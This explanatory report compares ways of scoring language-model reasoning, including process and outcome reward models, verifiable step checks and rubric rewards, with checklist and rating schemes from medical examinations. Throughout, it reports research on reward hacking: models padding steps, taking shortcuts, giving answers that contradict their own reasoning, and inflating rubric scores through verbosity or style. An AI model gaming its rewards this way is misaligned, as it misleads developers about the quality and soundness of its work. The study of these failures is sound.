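Unlike soldiers in a review, who can keep quiet about what they considered, a language model usually writes out its reasoning, so a developer can grade what it wrote as well as its answer.

Suppose a model gets this problem: a pharmacy has 60 boxes of 12 tablets, sets aside a quarter of the tablets and divides the rest equally among ten wards. Each ward should get 54. The model writes:

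1. 60 × 12 = 720 tablets in all.
2. A quarter of 720 is 180.
3. 720 − 180 = 560 tablets remain.
4. 560 ÷ 10 = 56 tablets per ward.

Only the third step is wrong, since 540 tablets remain.

### Scoring the answer

The simplest grader is an answer checker, a program that compares the final answer with the known one:

R = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The pharmacy solution gets 0. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training in which the model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a program could find it. For programming problems, a checker ran the model's code against test cases.

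Some checkers give partial credit. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) uses one that gives 3 points for an exact answer, 0.9 for an answer within 10% and 0.5 for one within 20%. Other wrong answers lose 1.5 points. The pharmacy solution would earn 0.9, because 56 is within 10% of 54. The score depends on the size of the error rather than the quality of the reasoning, so an equally careless slip in the hundreds column would have earned less.

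An answer checker needs to know the right answer, and nobody knows it when customers ask a model new questions. An outcome reward model estimates instead how likely a solution is to have the right answer:

p = ORM(q, x)

Here q is the question and x is the whole solution. To train such a model, a developer collects many solutions to questions with known answers, has a program mark each solution right or wrong, and trains the reward model to predict the mark. The developer can then use the reward model to choose among solutions to questions that come without answers.

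### Scoring the steps

A process reward model estimates whether each step is correct, given the question and the steps before it. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the formula, in slightly different notation, as:

pₜ = PRM(q, x₁ … xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Suppose the four pharmacy steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9. The fourth scores well because its division is right if 560 tablets remain. To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine the step scores into one number. The developer can multiply them, and 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 gives about 0.31, an estimate of the probability that every step is correct. Or the developer can take the minimum, 0.4, and so rate the solution by its weakest step.

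Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. Twenty sound steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.36, barely more than the flawed pharmacy solution gets, but a minimum of 0.95. The choice between product and minimum may matter little in practice. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used a process reward model to choose among solutions to competition problems. The chosen solution was right for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

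For reinforcement learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the process reward as a sum over the T steps:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

If the step scores are simply added up, a model can raise its total by adding trivial steps. The pharmacy steps add up to 3.15, and two extra trivial steps at 0.95 each would raise the total to 5.05 without correcting the subtraction. Developers can avoid this by averaging the scores or by penalising overly long solutions.

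### Where step labels come from

A process reward model needs examples of good and bad steps. Lightman and colleagues paid people to read solutions and mark each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The labellers knew the final answer but saw no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method. To qualify for the main phase, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

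Most of those solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest version of the reward model, so each of these contained at least one mistake that the model did not detect. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

Labelling by hand is slow and needs people who know the subject, as *MM-PRM* (2025) notes. The cheaper method is to have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and count how often it succeeds:

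step score = completions that reach the right answer ÷ completions tried

In the pharmacy problem, seven of eight completions from step 2 might reach 54, giving that step a score of 0.875. From step 3, perhaps one of eight would reach 54 because the model corrects the error, giving a score of 0.125. This method labels each step without anyone having to read it. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a reward model trained on such automatic labels and reports that they correlate strongly with human labels.

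However, these labels measure the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is right, a difference that Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) stress in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. A capable model often corrects an earlier mistake, as Yeadon and colleagues saw in physics, and the mistaken step then gets a high score. A correct step in a very hard problem can get a low score because every completion fails later.

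The difference appears in scores on ProcessBench, a test in which a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines accuracy on solutions with errors and solutions without them. Fan and colleagues list scores for two reward models built from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The one trained on PRM800K scores 56.5, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scores 28.9.

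### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared supervising a model's final answers with supervising its reasoning steps, using a set of school arithmetic problems called GSM8K. They trained one version of their 70-billion-parameter model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer, without checking the steps. They trained another version to imitate worked solutions written by people, which supervises every step. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per question, and the researchers either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one.

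| Training | How they chose the answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on answers alone produced nearly as many right answers, although it used at most four tokens of human writing per question instead of hundreds. But the model reached more of those right answers through faulty steps. In one example, it was calculating how many face masks a man uses in two days, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and still got the correct answer, 12. The last column is imprecise because the annotators often disagreed, and its first figure could be as low as 7.9% or as high as 31.7%.

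Sounder steps also made it easier to tell when the model was wrong. When Uesato and colleagues let the model skip the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, the error rate fell by a factor of about five for the version trained on worked solutions and about three for the version trained on answers.

The outcome reward model graded steps fairly well. Its scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed only 77% of the time with the labels it was trained on, which marked final answers as right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that mathematics may be unusual because a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

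Six months later, Lightman and colleagues judged process supervision more favourably. They built on GPT-4 and used harder problems from high-school competitions. For each of 500 test problems, the model wrote 1,860 solutions and a reward model picked one. The process reward model's picks were right 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than the outcome reward model's. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from newly released science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

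The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. They used their large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained the small reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model worked better than those from checking answers, probably because the large model also marked down solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

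Lightman and colleagues attribute most of their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of labelling. The earlier team had 9,856 step labels, about one for every 80 in PRM800K, and in the small-model experiment a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels. Another difference is that Uesato and colleagues trained models to solve problems, while Lightman and colleagues trained only the grader that picks a solution and never used it as a reward. A grader that picks solutions well can still fail when used in training. Lightman and colleagues also did not check whether the chosen solutions were sound, so their result covers only whether the answers were right.

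Uesato and colleagues also gave another reason for grading steps, though they could not test it on arithmetic problems. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action on its merits when it happens, the assistant gets no reward for changing what they will want later.

### Why DeepSeek trained R1 without step scores

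DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models early in its work on R1 but abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. The company also found that using a learned reward model "inevitably" leads to gaming, and that retraining the reward model to counter this takes a lot of resources.

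The objection about gaming also applies to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek-AI avoided for reasoning tasks too. The objection doesn't apply to a program that checks steps against known facts. DeepSeek-AI adds that its failure with process reward models doesn't mean they can't work. R1's success shows that a developer can get strong mathematical performance without them, but it doesn't show how sound the reasoning is.

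The company did reward one feature of the written reasoning. Its first model mixed English and Chinese, so R1's reward included the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

Later researchers have looked for step scores that cost less or are harder to game. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the task as adding step scores without losing the reliability of checking the final answer. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) combines a fifth of PRM800K with solutions labelled only by outcome.

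### Step-checkers trained on outcomes alone

Fan and colleagues train a grader without giving it step labels. In their method, TIPS, the grader is a language model that reads a solution, writes out its thinking, labels each step valid or invalid, and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 if not. The reward doesn't directly depend on its own step labels, but a grader that checks steps carefully should predict the outcome better, so training should reinforce careful checking. Uesato and colleagues had seen a similar effect without aiming for it.

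Training on 3,200 solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 60.3 to 85.2. The trained model scored higher than GPT-5.4 (79.4) and Claude Opus 4.7 (79.3), neither of which was specially trained to grade, but lower than OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). Written thinking was essential to the gain. When Fan and colleagues had a related model give its labels without thinking first, training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

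Training improved the grader's ability to find errors much more than its ability to choose answers. Given eight solutions to each problem from another model, the grader picked a correct one 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after. Choosing the most common answer was right 67.8% of the time, and a perfect grader would have reached 78.1%. TIPS may therefore be of little use to a developer who only wants to pick answers, but it helps a lot in showing a student where a solution went wrong.

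Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for the method to work. In words, their bound is:

information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

A is how uncertain the outcome is before the grader starts to think. B is the uncertainty that corresponds to the grader's final error rate, and C is the uncertainty that would remain if someone knew which steps were valid. All three are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose the grader starts with no idea whether a solution is right (A = 1), its final grade is wrong 10% of the time (B = 0.47), and knowing which steps are valid nearly settles the outcome (C = 0.1). Its written thinking must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about which steps are valid. If C is 0.5 instead, that minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

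C is small in mathematics, where valid steps lead to a right answer. It is larger when a model carries out a task with software tools, because the task can fail for reasons other than the model's actions. On a benchmark of such tasks, the same Qwen3 model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error. Medicine would probably be difficult for the same reason, because sound reasoning can still lead to the wrong diagnosis, as Ruth's did with the breathless patient.

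The method can also go wrong in training. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for predicting outcomes. In all these tests the grader assessed finished solutions, so the results don't show how well it would work as the reward for training a solver.

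### Steps that a program can check

A program that checks steps against known facts gives a solver much less to exploit than a learned grader does. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, call this verifiable process supervision and tested it mainly on chess. They first trained models on 10,000 analyses in a fixed format, each covering three candidate moves. For every move, the model states facts such as what it captures, how play would probably continue, and the chance of winning. A program extracts these claims and compares them with the rules of chess or the verdict of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. The reward is:

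R = R_format + R_answer + λ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K)

Each r is the score from 0 to 1 for one type of claim, each w is its weight, and λ sets how much the reasoning counts relative to the answer. During training, the weights shift towards the types of claim the model gets wrong most often. For example, if the model averaged 0.9 on claims about captures and 0.5 on claims about winning chances, one possible setting would give them weights of 0.31 and 0.69.

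The table compares this reward with one for the answer alone. An analysis is consistent if the final answer follows from it. In chess, this means that the model plays the move it has just rated most likely to win.

| Model and task | Correct, answer reward | Correct, answer and step reward | Consistent before reinforcement learning | Consistent, answer reward | Consistent, answer and step reward |
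|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chess | 53.4% | 53.6% | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chess | 54.1% | 54.5% | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 76.0% | 76.3% | 82.1% | 62.1% | 88.9% |

Rewarding steps barely changed accuracy but changed the reasoning a lot. With an answer reward alone, the Llama model chose a move that contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions, so the analysis can have had little influence on the move. On GSM8K, step rewards raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5%. That share was 63.8% before reinforcement learning, so the answer reward had not made the arithmetic worse, but it had made the final answer less likely to match the working.

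Some of the improvement follows from the design, because the researchers tested much the same claims they had rewarded. They also had three AI models score the chess analyses from 1 to 5 and compared versions of equal accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the overall score was 3.42 with step rewards and 2.58 without. The gain was far larger for clarity (3.75 against 2.43) than for relevance (2.86 against 2.50), so the judges may have been responding partly to the tidy format. The method also works only in subjects where a program can check the claims. A program could check Tom's reading of the ECG against a cardiologist's report, but not whether he weighed the evidence sensibly.

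### A direct comparison on arithmetic

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K with five mixtures of the two rewards. Their process reward is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in a worked solution, with a penalty if the model's answer is more than 1.5 times as long. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions. For four of the versions, they also checked whether the reasoning was valid (logically well formed) on 45 questions.

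| Reward | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Half and half | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |

Training with process rewards alone produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that process rewards made steps more valid, but in their figures this holds only when the reward also gave a little weight to the outcome. With process rewards alone, the model wrote long solutions and sometimes repeated steps or contradicted itself. It earned credit for matching individual calculations, even if they didn't form an argument.

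The ten-point gain in accuracy is much larger than the 0.3-point gain that Kim and colleagues found on the same problems with a model of similar size. One likely reason is that a weak model gets too little information from right-or-wrong rewards. Palandye and colleagues had the model attempt each question five times. If it succeeds one time in ten, all five attempts fail 59% of the time. Every attempt then scores the same as the group average, so the model learns nothing from the question. Step scores still separate the better attempts from the worse ones. Kim and colleagues' model reached 76% with outcome rewards, so it needed the extra information less. The process reward also depends partly on getting the right answer, because the last calculation in a worked solution is usually the answer.

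Both models are tiny by current standards, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs, so the dip at 10% process could be chance. Across the two comparisons, neither accuracy nor a high step score guaranteed sound reasoning. A developer who cares about soundness therefore has to measure it separately.

### Right answers by shortcut

Large models also reach right answers by routes that examiners did not intend. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a shortcut if the model skipped the step the problem was meant to test and instead guessed, searched for or recalled an answer and checked that it fit. Checking an answer already derived, or working through every possible case, did not count.

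Shortcuts were much more common on hard problems. They appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers, the share containing shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model included for comparison, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7%. In physics, most shortcuts involved stating a formula without deriving it, while in chemistry, models more often guessed the answer itself.

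A shortcut can be sound reasoning. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until a set matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so if the multiplication is right, the answer is proven. An examiner should mark this solution down when testing for a particular skill, but not when checking whether the answer is justified. Yeadon and colleagues checked whether answers were justified, which helps explain why they found a failed argument behind only about 1% of right answers.

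The rates come from a panel of three AI judges. Compared with experts, the panel missed 39% of shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. With those error rates, it would flag too few solutions if more than about 30% were shortcuts, and too many if fewer were. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, which follows only when shortcuts are common. The panel must raise fewer false alarms on easy problems, where it flagged almost nothing, but a figure such as 21% could be too high or too low. Gemini's low rate is also not quite comparable with most of the others, because Gemini was one of the judges and could not grade itself. For its solutions, both remaining judges had to agree before one counted as a shortcut, instead of any two of three.

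The audit can't show that rewarding answers caused the shortcuts, since it did not vary how the models were trained. The rate of shortcuts fell from one version to the next in two model families. In the third, Claude Opus, it fell until version 4.7 and then rose. The kind of answer required may also matter. Shortcuts were least common, at 16%, on a physics benchmark that requires formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

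Ren and colleagues also told models not to take shortcuts and let them decline problems they could not solve rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. By the panel's count, about three-fifths of the lost correct answers had depended on shortcuts. However, the instructions and the judges' criteria came from the same expert labels, so some models may have presented guesses in a form that the judges accept as derivations. Experts could measure how often that happened by marking the new solutions without knowing which instructions the model had received.

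## Turning reasoning into a score: checklists, overall ratings and expert agreement

A person or a model has to judge most professional reasoning and turn that judgement into a number, because a program can't check it as it would a sum or a chess move. Examiners in medicine do this by ticking items on a checklist, rating a whole performance, or comparing a candidate's answers with those of experts. Candidates can game each of these scores, and AI developers who use rubrics as rewards have run into some of the same problems.

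### Checklists that reward thoroughness

The patient management problems of the 1970s let candidates pick questions, tests and treatments from long lists. Because scoring keys gave credit for each useful choice, a candidate who ordered everything in the textbook could outscore a doctor who went straight to the test that mattered. This is one likely reason experienced doctors didn't always outscore junior ones.

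The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the national licensing examination, replaced these exercises in 1992. The Council's *Guidelines for the Development of Key Feature Problems & Test Cases* (2012) tell test writers to identify a case's key features, meaning the steps that are critical or that candidates are most likely to get wrong, and to give credit for nothing else. In a case of knee pain, for example, a candidate might get a point for considering an infected joint, which new doctors tend to miss, and none for listing other diagnoses. The cases are also shorter, which helps with case specificity because 30 to 40 fit into half a day instead of 10 to 12.

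One example in the guidelines is a woman, 31 weeks pregnant, with bright red bleeding and no pain. The likely cause is placenta previa, in which the placenta lies over or near the cervix. Candidates name one diagnosis and then choose their next steps from a list of 16. There is one point for each of four key features:

- naming placenta previa
- not doing a pelvic examination, which may cause fatal bleeding
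- not sending the patient home
- ordering a pelvic ultrasound

The case score is the average of the four feature scores. Anyone who chooses more than six steps scores zero on the last three features, so a candidate who ticks all 16 can score at most 25%.

The limit of six stops candidates from ordering everything. But because the score is an average, a candidate who orders the pelvic examination, which could kill the patient, still scores 75% if everything else is right.

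### Experienced doctors and checklists

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) provide the best-known evidence against checklists in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. They compared 14 experienced physicians, 14 residents and 14 students in two psychiatry stations. The physicians did better than the other groups on overall ratings but worse on checklists, probably because experienced doctors drop a line of questioning once an early answer makes it pointless, and so skip some of the questions on the list. In a follow-up, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) filmed groups of the same sizes interviewing simulated patients to find out how experts' interviewing differs from novices'.

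In 2019, Wood and Pugh tested whether checklists fail to detect growing expertise, as many medical educators had come to believe. Residents in their first to fourth years of internal medicine training took a nine-station examination. Over three rounds, totaling 27 stations, ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and the two rose equally at 13.

Wood and Pugh tested only doctors in training, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one. Checklist scores may reflect doctors' growing skill until the end of residency and undervalue it only later, when doctors start to take shortcuts. The subject may matter too, since a psychiatric interview leaves more room for personal style than many tasks in internal medicine. Wood and Pugh's evidence is more relevant to an examination of residents, but a long checklist still risks undervaluing the skill of practising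 physicians.

Shortening the checklist helps. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) had four clinicians review checklists of about 20 items for each of six cases and pick out the items that help distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers then scored 155 students on both the full and the shortened lists.

| | Full list | Short list |
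|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the simulated patients who filled it in (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well items separate strong from weak students | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Internal consistency rose even though removing items usually lowers it. Yudkowsky and colleagues attribute the rise to dropping items that students perform without thinking. But generalizability, which estimates how well scores would hold up under different conditions, such as other cases, hardly changed, so case specificity remains a problem.

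### Rubrics as rewards

AI developers often use rubrics where there is no answer key, as with medical advice. For each question they write a list of weighted criteria, and a language model acts as judge and decides which ones an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as:

reward = (weight of desired features present + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

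Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on thousands of medical and science questions and had three leading models from different companies check the results. They found two separate problems.

One problem was that the judge misapplied the rubric. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, this got worse as training on medical tasks went on. All three checking models rejected 39% of its newly given credit early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Judges also gave credit for claims that the answer only implied, or for a related but different idea.

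The other problem remained even when the judge was good. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checking models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. When given the rubric, the checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

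The rubrics rewarded thoroughness, much as patient management problems did. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

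The judges who worked without a rubric were also AI models, and they may share blind spots. Their judgments seem to conflict with an independent measure: the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end on HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. However, 76% of HealthBench's weight also rewards including things, so it is a poor test of whether a model has learned to include too much. Ratings by physicians who had not seen any rubric would settle the question.

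### Hiding part of the rubric

A model trained on a fixed rubric can learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers. For example, it can satisfy "well organised" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the answer says. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. They grade all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so that comparisons between them are fair, and use the full rubric for testing.

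Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. In ordinary training of an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores.

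| | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best. At 60%, the medical model did slightly worse than with the full rubric, probably because too few criteria remained to cover everything that matters.

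Most of dropout's benefit came from slowing the decline after the peak, although in science it also raised the peak slightly. A developer who can check with a stronger judge could therefore get much of the benefit by stopping training at the peak. Dropout also does not stop gaming. In medicine, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected fell only from 40.4% to 37.2%.

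It is also unclear why the method works. Yang and colleagues show that, averaged over many steps, dropout does not change the relative pressure towards each criterion. It adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. They suggest that this noise makes tricks harder to learn, but they present this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria both reward neat organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which raises that figure to 50%. It improved the stronger judge's scores further at every model size.

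Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers. Examination writers value such items, but in training this method did worse than the ordinary rubric, averaging 27.0 in medicine. This may be because the criteria on which answers differ most are often the ones the model is learning to game. Each method had only one training run, so the difference could also be due to chance.

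### Grouping criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames adding up criteria, which lets a model make up for missing the one decision that matters with points from other criteria. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever, and the rubric gives 3 points for asking the baby's age, 3 for saying that a feverish baby under three months needs urgent care, and 2 each for advice on fluids and on taking a temperature. A short reply that meets only the first two criteria gets 6 out of 10, while a long reply that meets all of them except the one on urgent care gets 7.

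The first two criteria could instead form one group, worth 6 points if the reply meets both and nothing otherwise, and the last two could form another group worth 4. The short reply would still score 6, but the long one would drop to 4.

The researchers tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model, averaging three training runs for each method. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria such as whether an emergency referral is clear rather than buried in the text. Practising clinicians wrote these criteria, and the researchers kept them out of training. An AI judge assigned both scores.

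| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit under a condition such as delaying urgent care. The Canadian scoring key similarly gave zero for choosing more than six steps.

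Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing their wording, whereas shortening the answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that adding up the criteria caused part of the loss in medicine. It did not cause all of it, since every rubric-trained model remained well below the untrained one. Points from different groups still add up, so a model can still gain by writing more. In science, however, grouping the original wording helped little, and in creative writing the weighted sum raised appropriateness.

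Grouping criteria also makes the judge's task harder. Every group is a compound criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often accept an answer that meets only part of one. A developer who groups criteria should check that the judge withholds credit when one part is missing.

A model trained to imitate a set of good answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the models trained with any of these rewards. Its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7), but its accuracy on a multiple-choice medical test fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's stayed at about 65%.

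The researchers also found a way to spot a bad incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. When the same criteria were grouped, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3, but deleting the recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8. Under ProRubric, the deletion lowered it by 2.2. Medical schools could test a checklist the same way by scoring a transcript, removing the most important question, and scoring it again.

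### Overall ratings

In medicine, giving one score for the whole list did as well as ProRubric. This resembles an overall rating by an examiner who has read the checklist, and overall ratings have also worked well in medical examinations. In *The risks of thoroughness*, Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) assessed 39 students with detailed checklists and 57 others with a single rating at each of the same eight stations. The examiners who gave ratings had not first filled in a checklist that could have guided them. Ratings were as consistent as checklists across examiners and stations, and correlated about as well with a multiple-choice test. The groups were too small to rule out modest differences.

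An examiner who gives a single rating can credit an unexpected approach or mark down a dangerous omission that no checklist writer foresaw. But a rating alone doesn't tell the student what to change, and it can reflect the examiner's prejudices. Checklists don't always give better feedback, though. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that they often fail to show whether a poor performance came from a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning.

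Candidates can game an overall rating through style, which may also sway law professors' marks. Style can influence a process reward model too. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a solver with one such model and found that 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when they reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. The solver's accuracy on the competition problems it trained on never exceeded 4%. Both models were small and the problems very hard, so the 43% figure may not apply to stronger models.

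One remedy is to have examiners rate a few broad areas separately, such as history-taking and communication. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* describes growing evidence that these ratings are more reliable than a checklist, but concludes that no method is best for every examination.

Medical schools also combine the two approaches. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a final-year examination at Leeds in which examiners score about 13 items per station. Some items combine several actions into one judgement, such as the quality of a decision. Items can have up to three levels, and the more important ones carry more marks.

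Homer and colleagues then rescored one year's results with simple, nearly equal weights. Pass-or-fail decisions changed for only eight candidates, or 3%. If a tenth of the year's candidates are borderline, as they assume, those eight equal about 30% of the borderline group. The original weights also agreed better with examiners' overall grades. Some schools also require each candidate to pass a minimum number of stations, which limits how far strong results at some stations can make up for failing others, much as grouping does within a rubric.

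### Agreement with experts

The script concordance test measures how closely candidates agree with a panel of experienced doctors, whereas checklists and ratings need an examiner to decide what good reasoning looks like. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) explain in *Script Concordance Tests* that it is for uncertain cases, in which even experts can't give a single solution. Each question offers a possible diagnosis or plan and then a new piece of information. The candidate rates how the information affects that option on a scale from −2 to +2. Researchers have also given these tests to AI models.

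Take the breathless woman from the start of this report. A question might read: "If you were thinking of a blood clot in the lung, and then learned that she had taken a long flight a week ago, this diagnosis would become…" On the diagnostic scale, −2 means very unlikely, 0 means neither more nor less likely, and +2 means very likely. Ten experts answer, and each answer's credit is:

credit = experts who chose that answer ÷ experts who chose the most popular answer

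| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

The scoring allows for honest disagreement. Fournier and colleagues report that a test with 20 cases and 60 questions takes only about an hour and has a Cronbach's alpha above 0.75.

The scoring key gives odd results, however. A candidate who chooses +2 correctly sees that the flight makes a clot more likely but overstates the effect, and earns 0.2, the same as a candidate who thinks the flight makes a clot less likely. Someone who thinks the flight makes no difference earns 0.6, not far below the 0.72 that the ten experts would average on their own key.

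The midpoint is also a safe guess. If the experts had leaned the other way, with 1, 5, 3, 1 and 0 of them choosing the answers from −2 to +2, the midpoint would still have earned 0.6. A candidate can get that credit without knowing which way the evidence points.

In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) rescored a test that students had already taken and found that a candidate who chose the midpoint every time would have beaten most of those who used the scale as intended. Candidates could also have raised their scores sharply by never choosing −2 or +2. This scoring makes the test easy to game and penalises people who naturally express themselves more strongly. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that they could not recommend it.

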